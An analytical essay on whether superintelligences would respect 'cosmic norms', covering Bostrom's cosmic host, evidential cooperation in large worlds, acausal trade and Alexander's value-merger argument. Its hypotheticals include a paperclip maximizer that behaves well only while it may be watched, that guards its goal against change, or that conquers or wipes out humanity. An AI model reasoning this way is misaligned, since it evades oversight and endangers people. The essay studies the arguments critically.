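ukc10014 describes three routes by which norms could form: contact, influence and correlation. Civilizations in contact could negotiate, trade or fight, though their messages might take thousands of years to arrive, and each might be able to check the other's conduct only where their territories meet. A strong civilization might instead influence regions that it does not govern, because this is cheaper than conquering them. Correlation requires no contact at all, because it relies on acausal cooperation between civilizations that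 reason similarly. This is the most speculative route, because minds with very different origins may not reason similarly enough for one's choice to indicate another's.

A norm, as ukc10014 defines it, is a standard of conduct that several agents understand, expect one another to follow, and maintain by enforcing it on each other or restraining themselves. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination. By this test, a simulator who would switch off any paperclip machine that misbehaves has not established a norm, and neither has an empire that can easily crush every newcomer.

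The machine would have a prudential reason to obey under either norms or domination, so the incentive argument could work equally well with both. But the moral reasons to obey would be weaker under domination. Bostrom's definition of the host does not distinguish the two, because it depends only on whose preferences and agreements dominate. His example of the warring countries is also ambiguous. An arbitrator whom both countries want is helping them keep a norm, but if the arbitrator stays on after both have changed their minds, the rule may hold only because they are too weak to resist.

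### Prudential and moral reasons to comply

A prudential reason comes from an agent's own interests or goals. A driver who slows down to avoid a fine has one. The paperclip machine would have one if it expected following cosmic norms to lead to more paperclips.

Bostrom thinks there might also be moral reasons to follow cosmic norms, which could be constitutive, derivative or epistemic. The reasons are constitutive if cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is. In that case, if destroying an inhabited planet for its iron violated the host's norms, the violation would be at least part of what made it wrong, much as the usage of English speakers is what makes a sentence good English.

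Even if cosmic norms are not part of morality itself, we might have reasons to respect them that derive from more familiar duties to cooperate or defer to others. Suppose you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it against their wishes. Bostrom adds that a guest may have a reason to follow odd house rules. A new immigrant may have a reason to obey a mildly harmful law even when nobody would notice a violation.

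Epistemic reasons to follow cosmic norms assume moral realism, under which the host's opinions cannot make anything right. But those opinions may be better evidence of what is right than ours, as a doctor's opinion about an illness is usually better evidence than the patient's. The host's members know far more than humans about nearly everything else, and Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be more reliable than they are about ethics.

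One difficulty is that we cannot ask the cosmic host what its norms are. Bostrom suggests that we reserve some resources until we know more, and that we imagine how a moral question would look to a disinterested observer or to one with a different evolutionary origin. This exercise may correct some human biases, but it still relies on human imagination. The argument also assumes that being much better at other subjects makes the host better at ethics, which is as doubtful for the host as for a superintelligence.

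### Which reasons would move a superintelligence?

Bostrom presumes that a superintelligence would recognize whatever reasons there are for respecting cosmic norms. If the reasons are prudential, he thinks superintelligences "may be expected to comply". If they are moral, compliance may depend on whether the superintelligence has intrinsic moral motivation, meaning it cares about acting morally for its own sake.

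The difference arises because an agent can know what is moral without caring about it, which was also a problem for the moral convergence claim. A prudential reason depends on goals the agent already has, but a moral reason may be unrelated to them. For example, the strong passenger may understand why it would be wrong to close the window and still close it.

A prudential reason may also be too weak to justify following the norms. Suppose that the paperclip machine would make 2% fewer paperclips if it followed them, but would gain the equivalent of 20% of its possible output if a host exists and responds favorably. It should comply only if it thinks the chance of such a response is above 10%. If following the norms meant making 90% fewer paperclips, it should not comply even if it were certain of the response. Bostrom thinks that cosmic cooperation deserves some investment if it has even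 a small chance of working, which is reasonable as long as the investment is small compared with the possible gain. He later suggests that the norms may allow each member to use part of its resources for its own purposes, which would reduce how much it gives up by complying.

An agent can lose a prudential reason by learning more. Bostrom draws an analogy with people behind a "veil of ignorance", who don't know what their position in society will be. Even a selfish person has a reason to choose fair rules behind the veil, but may lose it after learning that they are rich. Similarly, a paperclip machine that isn't sure whether it is in a simulation has a reason to behave well in case someone is watching, but loses that reason if it later finds strong evidence that nobody is. Bostrom raises this problem for a later, better-informed humanity, but it seems at least as serious for a superintelligence,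 which would be much better at finding such evidence.

The machine would keep behaving well if it had come to value the norms for their own sake by then. Bostrom calls this process "intrinsification", in which something that begins as a reliable route to reward becomes a final goal. A child who shares toys to win praise, for example, may grow into an adult who cares about fairness. But in humans certain emotions and biases aid this process, and he suggests that psychopaths may lack them. A machine may lack them too. The paperclip machine would also have its usual reason to protect its goal from such a change.

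If that is right, a superintelligence would not become moral just by complying for prudential reasons. Bostrom thinks morality may even require us to internalize some moral motivations, in which case someone who behaved well only out of fear of punishment would be morally defective. The machine's motives might not matter much to people who share a planet with it, as long as its reasons to comply lasted.

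### What the norms might require

Bostrom offers a few guesses about what cosmic norms require. We should avoid harming things that the host probably cares about, help with cooperation that benefits everyone, secure resources that we later place under the control of cosmic norms, and be modest and willing to learn. He adds that the norms might have a simple summary, such as "Loving kindness". It is hard to derive much guidance from these guesses. For example, we can't act on the first one until we know what the host cares about.

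The 2024 draft mostly describes the character of what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates broadly, respects the host's preferences and does not push too hard for its own. Bostrom leaves open how much each party's wishes would count. Each person, each civilization, or each joule of free energy might count for one vote. Counting by energy could favor whoever had taken the most territory, while counting by person might protect a small planet with many inhabitants.

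ukc10014 goes further and suggests a minimal set of norms. Agents should keep an accurate picture of the world, give some weight to every being with moral status, and put the prevention of extreme suffering first. They should also cooperate with similar agents elsewhere and avoid irreversible choices. These norms would give humans some protection, though people dispute the priority on suffering. But the proposal is for reflective, cooperative agents that care about what happens across the universe, and it isn't surprising if agents like that could agree on something of this kind. The paperclip machine has an obvious use for an accurate picture of the world. It would need some further incentive to give weight to every being with moral status.

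Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the norms are. But ukc10014 points out that reasoning alone may not settle even whether a host exists, and that observations, such as signs of another civilization, might be needed. A superintelligence could therefore be far better than us at this kind of reasoning and still be very uncertain about what to do.

The norms also would not necessarily favor humans. Bostrom argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a machine that respected the host's norms would give the host influence in our region. He also argues that the host may dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build one. A machine fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

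It is less clear whether the host would want the machine to share human values. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy with limited resources, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might prefer that we succeed in giving a superintelligence our values if failures were likely to produce machines with competing and insatiable goals. But if such failures generally produce machines with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of those machines, it might prefer that we fail too.

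## How cooperation without contact changes conduct and leaves values alone

Civilizations that never meet might still have an incentive to respect each other's wishes. The most detailed account of this incentive is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar distant agents choose. Oesterheld (2017) set out the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* under its earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

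The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "superrationality" for a way of thinking about games like this one. Twenty people each get a letter and must choose whether to cooperate or defect without talking to one another. Anyone who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and anyone who defects gets $5. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. Defecting earns a person $5 more whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with more players. But suppose the players also learn from the letter that all 20 think about such puzzles in similar ways. Evidential decision theory can then recommend cooperating, as it does when someone plays against a near-copy of themselves.

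Oesterheld thinks this reasoning seldom matters on Earth, where people can usually see and respond to what others do, and where there are too few people for faint correlations to add up to much. In a very large universe, they could add up. If your cooperating made each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you could expect ten million more of them to do so. It wouldn't matter that most other agents had never heard of the idea, because they would behave the same way whatever you chose.

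The paperclip machine believes that agents with other goals exist far away, and that some of them reason much as it does. It could serve some of those goals while giving up few paperclips, for instance by using material that is nearly useless for making them. If it helps, agents that reason similarly are probably helping too, so it may expect more paperclips in the universe as a whole, even though its own region will contain fewer.

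Nobody needs to check whether anyone else kept a promise. The machine can't gain by only pretending to help, because its own half-hearted effort would be evidence that others elsewhere are making half-hearted efforts too.

An agent that cooperates this way doesn't have to help the same agents that help it. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who reason alike and don't know their places in it. Each can give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to them, but someone who gives has evidence that the person before them gave too. Similarly, a powerful civilization might have a reason to spare a weak one that could never return the favor, because the powerful civilization's choice is evidence of how even stronger civilizations treat those weaker than themselves.

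### An illustration with paperclips and thumbtacks

The numbers in this example are invented. Besides the paperclip machine, there are 1,000 other paperclip makers and 1,000 thumbtack makers. None of these agents can reach any other. Each wants as much of its own product as possible, no matter where it is made. An agent that cooperates gives up 4 units of its own product and makes 7 units of the other. The probability that any given other agent cooperates is higher by d if the paperclip machine cooperates than if it defects.

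The machine can then expect 1,000 × d more thumbtack makers to cooperate, each making 7 units of paperclips. But it also loses 4 units itself, and 1,000 × d more of its fellow paperclip makers will each give up 4. It cares about those paperclips as well, so it has to count them. Cooperating is worth it if

1,000 × d × 7 > (1 + 1,000 × d) × 4,

which holds when d is greater than 4/3,000, or about 0.0013.

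| Thumbtack makers | d | What the machine cares about | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Paperclips anywhere | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Paperclips anywhere | 70 | 44 |
| 500 | 0.01 | Paperclips anywhere | 35 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Paperclips in its own region | 0 | 4 |

If the only other agent were a thumbtack maker, d would have to be greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. With thousands of agents, a correlation too weak to notice in any one of them is enough.

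But large numbers don't help if there are too few thumbtack makers relative to paperclip makers. With only 500 thumbtack makers, the machine would gain 3,500d by cooperating and lose 4 + 4,000d, so cooperating is a net loss at every d. A stronger correlation increases that loss, because it adds more losses from fellow paperclip makers than gains from thumbtack makers.

### Why the goal does not change

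In the second row of the table, the paperclip machine makes thumbtacks only because it expects more paperclips that way, though an observer might conclude that it has come to care about thumbtacks. Oesterheld says that agents who compromise like this can be seen as adopting a new utility function, "but only because it benefits their current utility function." He compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. If the machine learned there were no other agents in the universe, it would have no reason to make another thumbtack.

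Ordinary compromise works the same way. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest for control of the future between people who want to preserve ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, and otherwise gets nothing. A deal that protected what each side cared about most might be worth 60 to each, compared with an expected 50 from fighting. Each side could accept the deal without giving the other's aims any moral weight.

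Cooperation can therefore serve terrible goals. Oesterheld imagines Hofstadter's game played by 20 sadists. Instead of dollars, they receive hours in which to torture someone. If their choices are correlated closely enough, each gets more hours by cooperating. The argument for cooperating in the original game therefore also applies here, and following it leads to more torture.

Oesterheld uses the case to argue that a decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals, not which goals it should have. ECL depends on this being true, because if every agent that reasoned correctly also came to want the same thing, there would be nobody with a different goal to trade with.

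### When the incentive exists

Changing the assumptions of the example one at a time shows what the incentive depends on.

- The machine has to count what its choice is evidence for. If it follows causal decision theory, it sees a loss of 4 units and no gain, whatever d is.
- Its choice has to be correlated with the choices of agents that have *other* goals. Correlation with fellow paperclip makers only adds to the cost.
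- It has to care about outcomes in places it will never reach, and so do the agents it helps.
- It has to know roughly what those agents want and be able to provide it.
- There have to be gains to share. If cooperating cost 4 units and produced only 4, the machine would lose at every d.

The third and fourth conditions rule out some trades that look promising. Oesterheld describes a species that reasons perfectly about cooperation but cares only about its own members, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we did here could help them. A civilization of brilliant mathematicians who want only new theorems proved would be nearly as hard to help, since they would probably have already proved anything we could.

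Agents that don't know others' goals could also waste their effort to cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. For example, a machine that got everything right except our dislike of boredom might repeat one ideal experience forever. If distant agents' values are similarly fragile, a well-meant attempt to serve them might produce something nobody wants. Oesterheld replies that a cooperator doesn't have to serve any particular species, so an attempt that slightly misses one species' values may still benefit someone else. This helps if agents' actual values lie close together, but not if they form small clusters with wide gaps between them, and nobody knows which is the case.

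The last condition fails in another of Oesterheld's cases, where one ruler wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. Any steel a ruler spends on the other's goal is lost to its own, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. Both can gain if one region's resources are better suited to the other's product, or if each additional unit spent on a goal does less for it than the last. If each additional unit does *more*, compromise can be worse than gambling. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If M is the amount of matter at stake, this agent values a guaranteed half at M²/4 and a 50% chance of all of it at M²/2.

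### Choosing a compromise

The example gave each agent only two options. Real agents could divide their resources in countless ways and would have to settle on compatible plans without talking. Oesterheld argues that to get all the possible gains, everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. If each agent gave extra weight to its own goal, they would miss trades in which each gave up slightly less than the other gained.

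Equal weights won't always work, because a millionaire who compromised on equal terms with a beggar might give up half a fortune and get little back. Oesterheld suggests, as one promising approach, scaling the utility functions so that each varies by the same amount across the possible outcomes. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) gives a case with two players where, under this method, one gives up 1 unit so that the other can gain 3. The first gets nothing in return, so a player who expected this would not join the compromise.

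Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem. The agents don't actually bargain, but they still have to arrive at the same compromise, and they might all think of a simple solution based on plausible principles. Treutlein favors the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains relative to no deal.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. When either of them spends x units on Bob's goal, that spending is worth √(2x) to him, so the first units each person spends on it add the most value. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. Both gain because the few units Alice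 spends on Bob's goal add a lot of value, while most of the units Bob had been spending on it added little.

Alice and Bob know what the other wants, but distant agents would have to guess. In Treutlein's fuller model, each player is a region of the universe cut off from the rest. Each has a type, which consists of its values and what it is able to do. A player knows its own type and has only probabilities for the others. When there are very many players, what a player does in its own region hardly affects its total, so a compromise benefits a given type if

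You can expect to gain from cooperation without contact when the total of what you gain from each other type's cooperation, weighted by that type's probability, is greater than what you lose from your own type's cooperation, weighted by your type's probability.

With equal numbers of paperclip and thumbtack makers, ½ × 7 is greater than ½ × 4, so the compromise is worthwhile. With half as many thumbtack makers as paperclip makers, ⅓ × 7 (about 2.3) is less than ⅔ × 4 (about 2.7), so the compromise isn't worthwhile. Players who were certain that everyone shared their type could not trade at all.

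The thumbtack makers would still gain a lot from the second deal, so there is room for different terms. Suppose that paperclip makers do only half as much, giving up 2 units of paperclips to make 3.5 of thumbtacks, while thumbtack makers still cooperate fully. Paperclip makers would then gain if d were above about 0.0013, and thumbtack makers if it were above about 0.0027. But a paperclip maker's cooperating half as much would have to be evidence that a thumbtack maker would cooperate fully, which is harder to believe than that similar agents facing the same choice would do the same thing.

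Uncertainty can quickly shrink the gains from trade. In a model with two types and square-root returns like Bob's, Treutlein finds that the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that each type assigns to the other. Halving that probability would leave about a quarter of the gains. When returns diminish faster, the gains start larger and fall more slowly.

Treutlein also asks whether cooperation could be an equilibrium, in which every agent chooses well given what it expects of the others. In the usual kind of equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its choice while the others' choices stayed fixed. Distant agents would then pursue their own goals, at least if each agent's total value is the sum of the value it assigns to each region. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best choice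 when every option is judged by what choosing it would indicate about the others. By this standard, a plan can be an equilibrium if it leaves every agent at least as well off as the usual equilibrium does, and the Nash bargaining solution meets that condition.

The model shows that agents who reason evidentially could cooperate, not that they would, because a universe in which nobody cooperates also passes the test. Whether they cooperate depends on how they think their choices are correlated, and Treutlein does not try to say how an agent could find that out. Some compromises are also unstable, because a group of agents could all do better by making a separate one. It is also unclear what "no deal" would mean among agents who never negotiate. If it meant carrying out threats, some agents could end up worse off than if they had all ignored each other.

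### Predicting a partner instead of resembling one

Agents might also cooperate at a distance by modeling each other in detail, which people usually call acausal trade when they distinguish it from ECL. One agent simulates the other or proves something about its program, and cooperates only if the other does. The two don't need to be alike, because this policy links their choices.

Each machine is hard to predict because it is also trying to predict the other. To work out whether the staple machine will cooperate, the paperclip machine has to work out what the staple machine expects the paperclip machine to do, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites work showing that programs that can read each other's code can sometimes escape this regress with mathematical proofs. ECL avoids it because the agents' similarity already links their choices.

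When AIs are in contact, one can read its partner's code and cooperate if it matches its own. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that this works even under causal decision theory, since what each program does depends causally on what it reads. But the paperclip machine can't read the code of a machine in another galaxy. It could only guess which machines exist there and simulate them, and they would have to do the same for it.

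Treutlein thinks that probably only superhuman AI could manage acausal trade, whereas humans might be able to take part in ECL. But he sees no sharp line between the two. Unless two agents are identical, working out what your choice implies about the other's may require considering how the other is reasoning about you. A superintelligence might be able to engage in both acausal trade and ECL, and where it could model its partners well, it would not need to resemble them as closely.

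### Would unlike minds choose alike?

The most serious doubt about ECL is whether the paperclip machine could learn anything from its own choice about minds with different origins and goals. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* raises a similar doubt about AIs that bargain with each other. Two agents can accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still reach different decisions, because they may model their situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts.

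Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is compatible with almost any goal, so there is no reason for correlation to be limited to near-copies with the same goals, and that with enough agents, even weak correlations suffice. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't help if the machine is much more strongly correlated with agents like itself. Suppose that d is 0.01 for its fellow paperclip makers and 0.005 for the thumbtack makers. The expected gain is then 35 and the expected loss is still 44. A million of each wouldn't change the result, because the gains and losses would grow together. With equal numbers and these payoffs, the correlation with thumbtack makers has to be more than 4/7 as strong as the correlation with other paperclip makers.

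Differences in circumstances might also break the correlation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* lists many of them. Some values are rarer, harder to serve or less well known than others, and some civilizations are much older. The post argues, however, that agents could still choose alike at a more general level. They might all adopt whatever rule would work best if everyone followed it, even though that would mean different actions for each of them.

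This reply makes sense, but it relies on agents being honest with themselves about which rule they are following. CLR warns against "superrationalizing", or believing that you follow one rule when a different one guides your conduct. If the paperclip machine decides to help only with goals that require metal, it may believe that this is the efficient rule for everyone. But if it chose the rule because it suits a maker of paperclips, its choice is evidence that other agents are choosing rules that suit *them*. Oesterheld makes the same point about a man named Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reasoning makes it more likely that a woman named Dana is making an exception for herself.

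Evidence from humans is mixed. When Hofstadter tried a version of his game on 20 people he knew, 14 defected. One had wanted to cooperate but couldn't dismiss the thought that his choice would not affect anyone else's. In other experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97% of people defected when told that their partner had defected and 84% when told that their partner had cooperated, but only 63% when told nothing. This would fit with people treating their own choice as evidence of their partner's until they have better evidence, though the usual explanation is that they are being irrational. Oesterheld concludes that most people don't have strong intuitions of this kind, so the choices of someone who takes ECL seriously are probably not strongly correlated with the average person's.

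Another objection is the tickle defense. Suppose a gene causes both a craving for gum and a throat disease. Chewing gum is then correlated with the disease, but if you already know how strong your craving is, you learn nothing more about your genes by giving in to it. Perhaps the paperclip machine would likewise learn nothing about other minds from its choice once it knew its own inclinations. Oesterheld answers that ECL relies on a different kind of correlation. Two calculators of the same design will give the same answer to a sum, but you can't know that answer from the design until you have worked it out. This is convincing for near-copies. But if the machine shared only part of its reasoning with another mind, it might understand that part before it finished deciding, and its final choice would then add little evidence about the other mind.

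Followers of causal decision theory reject the whole argument, but they might still have some reason to cooperate. Under their theory, it can be rational to commit now to cooperating with copies made of you later, since the commitment affects what those copies do. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, such copies arise all the time. But most of the paperclip machine's copies would share its goal of making paperclips, so this gives it little reason to make thumbtacks.

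The second way is through doubt about which decision theory is right. In the example with d at 0.01, cooperating gains a net 26 units if evidential theory is right and loses 4 if causal theory is. A machine that weighed the two results by their probabilities would cooperate if it gave evidential theory more than about a 13% chance. With 100,000 makers of each kind, about 0.13% would be enough. Treutlein mentions that anyone who gives evidential theory any credence at all may face a wager of this sort. The argument assumes that the machine hedges between theories instead of acting on the one it thinks most likely, and that a paperclip counts equally under both. If the universe is infinite, the sums may not be well defined, though Treutlein and Oesterheld expect that most of their conclusions would still hold if that problem were solved.

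Researchers have not resolved the doubts about correlation. CLR's *Overview* lists work on ECL from 2017 to 2025, including a piece on whether human choices are analogous to those of AIs, but adds that ECL is not currently a research priority for the center.

Knowing how others will choose weakens the evidential reason to cooperate, a further problem that would get worse as a machine became more intelligent. Oesterheld imagines that on your way to mail your answer to Hofstadter, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice is now almost no new evidence about theirs, so you have no evidential reason to cooperate. A superintelligence might learn enough about how minds develop to estimate quite precisely how many distant agents cooperate, and its d would then shrink toward zero.

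Oesterheld answers that agents should be "updateless", meaning they should do what they would have committed to doing before they learned such things. If all 20 players had made that commitment, the postal worker would have had much better news for them. But updatelessness requires more of the paperclip machine than evidential decision theory does. An evidential reasoner without that commitment could cooperate at first and stop once it knew enough about everyone else.

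## The argument that all superintelligences would merge into one moral law

If cooperating agents all maximize the same weighted sum of their goals, as Oesterheld recommends, they act as though they shared one goal. They might go further and agree to replace their separate goals with that sum, an agreement called a value merger or values handshake. In the boldest version of the incentive argument, superintelligences everywhere join one such merger, and the merged values are morality itself.

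In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested that AIs might prefer merging to trading. Dai starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners of a bigger company have more trouble making its staff serve their interests. Two AIs could instead create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. The third AI need not have interests of its own, so AIs might lose much less by merging than corporations do.

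### Dai's question and Nesov's reply

In 2009, Dai extended the idea to agents that never meet. Dai had posted *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that year on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and another member, Vladimir Nesov, commented that possible worlds can trade with each other. Dai asked whether this implied that "all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents across all possible worlds" should adopt a single set of preferences, as a compromise between everything they each wanted.

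Dai starts with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. If both adopt a common set of preferences, they are in effect cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Dai then imagines two agents in different possible worlds, each of which has worked out that the other would exist in its world. Each should adopt the common preferences in the expectation that the other will too. Repeating this for every agent in every possible world leads to one set of preferences for all.

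Nesov replied that it did imply this. In his example, a paperclip maximizer might wipe out humanity and only later notice that history could have gone differently, with people building an AI that shared their values. The maximizer would then give human values some weight and restore humanity from whatever information was left. In return, the AI in the other history would give some weight to paperclips.

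Another forum member doubted this, asking why human values would count for anything when they are a tiny and complicated target in a vast space of possible goals. Nesov answered that a goal's weight would depend on how likely it had been that someone would launch an AI with that goal. Humans would get a share because they had some chance of building an AI on their side, not because they were human.

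Dai then asked what rule would combine everyone's preferences, probabilities and resources into one compromise, and whether the rule had to be so obvious that everyone would pick it without discussion. That question is still a serious obstacle. Nesov also thought that agents would not need to change their preferences, because a merged agent is just another way of describing a group that cooperates. If so, the paperclip machine could take part and still want only paperclips.

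### Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander published the fullest version of the argument on April 1, 2018. Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) is an April Fools' speculation about the nature of God, and it opens with the remark that people who speculate on that day can always say they were kidding. It would be wrong to treat it as a settled position, but its steps are clear enough to examine:

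1. Every mathematically coherent universe exists, and simpler universes exist "more" in some sense. (This comes from the physicist Max Tegmark.)
2. In each universe, life leads to a technological civilization and then to a superintelligence that takes complete control.
3. Superintelligences cannot affect other universes, but they can work out what the simpler ones contain and trade acausally with the superintelligences there.
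4. Merging their values is more efficient than considering every possible trade separately.
5. Joining the merger always serves a superintelligence's own goals better than staying out, so every sane one joins.
6. Strong members may give weak members' values extra weight, because they might have been the weak ones.
7. The merged superintelligence then maximizes the total utility of everyone willing to join, and this is the moral law.

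The first premise, Tegmark's view that every coherent universe exists, solves a problem in Dai's version. If only one possible world is actual, the AI that humans failed to build does not exist and cannot make paperclips for anyone. Under Tegmark's view, the paperclip machine's partners are real, although it cannot reach them. Few people would accept that view merely to make the argument work, but a very large ordinary universe might contain many of the same partners.

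Alexander then imagines that the merged superintelligence could simulate people from other universes as they die and reward those who behaved well. This scenario relies on a contested view of consciousness, but the argument about superintelligences does not depend on the scenario.

In notes on the Issawiki page *The Hour I First Believed*, Issa Rice takes the argument seriously but objects to many of its steps. Rice finds it plausible that one dominant "universal law" will emerge and that many or most superintelligences will follow it, but expects that law to look mostly alien to us and nothing like the one Alexander describes.

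### Is a merger better than trade?

Alexander illustrates value mergers with a paperclip AI from Earth and a thumbtack AI from the Andromeda galaxy that meet midway between the two. Both know that the paperclip AI would win a war with 60% probability. If they fight, they will waste resources, the winner may be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser may wreck everything out of spite. They could divide the territory by treaty, but Alexander thinks they would do better to rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The merged AI could use each resource for the product that resource suited best, and it would face anyone else as a single power.

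Two AIs that both want to merge can still disagree about how to combine their goals, and the method greatly affects what the merged AI makes. Suppose they have 100 tons of steel, and a ton of steel makes a ton of either product. If the merged AI maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks, it will make 100 tons of paperclips and no thumbtacks, because each ton counts for more as paperclips. The thumbtack AI would never agree to that. If the merged AI instead maximizes paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4, it will make the intended 60-40 split, which scores about 51. An even split scores 50, and making only paperclips scores 0.

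Whether merging beats fighting also depends on how the AIs treat risk and how much a war would destroy. Alexander had used the idea in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), in which a newly built superintelligence negotiates with a simulation of an older one. A reader pointed out that an AI that values every paperclip equally would rather have a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips than be sure of half a universe. Such an AI is indifferent to risk, but it may still prefer to merge if a war would waste resources. If a war would destroy 10 of the 100 tons of steel, the paperclip AI would expect 54 tons of paperclips from fighting and 60 from the 60-40 mix, while the thumbtack AI would expect 36 tons of thumbtacks from fighting and 40 from the mix.

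But superintelligences in different universes cannot fight, so they have no war to avoid and no common enemy to face. They still gain if each makes what its own universe is suited to producing, but they could get that gain by trading, without changing what they want. Merging may save them from calculating each trade, but that is a much weaker reason to change their values than the threat of war.

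### Would every superintelligence join?

In his fifth step, Alexander argues that because joining a merger is better than staying out, every superintelligence will join the same one. Rice objects that two superintelligences might merge only with each other. A superintelligence might be better off in the universal merger than alone, but even better off in a smaller one.

Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack machines can gain 16 units between them by cooperating, and adding a weak staple machine raises the total to 18. If all three share equally, each gets 6, so the first two would do better on their own with 8 each. They will let the staple machine in only if it takes no more than 2. In other cases, no universal pact is stable. Suppose any two of the three could gain 12 units together, and the third would add nothing. However the three divide the 12 units, some pair will have 8 or less between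 them and could get 12 by leaving. Simple exchange of goods usually avoids this instability, but a pact that gave the weak extra weight could easily give them more than they add, and the strong would then do better without them.

Nesov had recognized a similar requirement in 2009, when he said that global cooperation must leave agents better off than merging within any smaller group would. Dai compared this condition to the core in game theory, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by acting on its own.

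Rice's second objection is that a superintelligence that follows causal decision theory has no reason to join. Noticing that other theories do better would not give it a reason to adopt one, because it would judge that change by its effects too, and the change would have none on other universes. The decision theory it starts with therefore still matters after it has improved itself as much as it wants to.

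Rice expects universes run by such superintelligences to be isolated, because the pact's members could not influence these superintelligences acausally and would have no reason to serve their goals. Alexander could say that these superintelligences are not "sane", but this would assume that causal decision theory is wrong, which most specialists deny.

Rice also doubts that one superintelligence would control each universe, because several AIs might compete without any of them winning. This objection seems less damaging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than humans, for example by combining their utility functions. If so, the competitors could first merge within their universe and then deal with other universes as a single agent.

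Even if everyone joined, universes would not all look the same. Rice points out that a universal law would contain many conditions, such as "if your universe has resource X, do Y". The paperclip machine might spend all its time making thumbtacks because its steel was best suited to them.

### Counting the weak as much as the strong

A merger that weighted members by strength would look more like an alliance of great powers than like morality. Alexander argues for equal weights using a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin, tells you it landed heads, and asks you for $5. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay after heads. His predictions are always right. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5, or $499,997.50. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying only costs you $5.

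Alexander thinks that someone designing an AI would want it to pay, and that similar reasoning could lead the rich to help the poor. If a rich person had been poor instead, they would have wanted the rich to be the kind of people who help. A strong superintelligence might then give extra weight to the values of the weak because it could have been weak itself.

This requires the updatelessness that Oesterheld also appeals to. In the 2009 discussion, one skeptic said you should keep the money because the game is over, and paying now cannot enrich you in a branch that did not happen. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a similar problem for ordinary agreements. Some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share uncertainty, so they have to make them before they learn too much. A superintelligence that already knows it is strong is too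 late to make such a deal, unless it acts on what it would have agreed to earlier.

In a more extreme case in Alexander's story, the older superintelligence demands that the younger one spare any civilization that might someday build a superintelligence, and threatens to destroy it if it would have done otherwise. The younger one agrees. A reader objected that an AI considering this promise already exists, so keeping the promise cannot protect the civilization that created the AI. The AI might do better to make peace with existing rivals and conquer everyone who has not yet built a superintelligence. Humans who hope a superintelligence will spare them for this reason are relying on it to reject that argument.

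Even an updateless machine may not gain from equal weights. Suppose one of two machines will have 90 tons of steel and the other 10, and each has an even chance of getting the larger amount. Each can expect 50 tons on average if they don't share, and is certain of 50 tons if they share equally. A machine that values every paperclip equally is indifferent between the two. Sharing helps only if additional steel matters less to a machine that already has a lot. For example, if value is the square root of the number of tons of steel, not sharing is worth about 6.3 on average and sharing about 7.1.

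It is also unclear which positions a machine should imagine swapping. Rice notes that Dai and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, have used this kind of reasoning to reach competing conclusions. Dai concluded that we might care less about the enormous value lost if space goes unsettled, while Karnofsky concluded that we should give more weight to views focused on the long-term future. Some superintelligences may also never have had a chance of being strong. One that wanted above all to leave resources unused would be weak in any history, so it could not easily have swapped positions with a strong machine.

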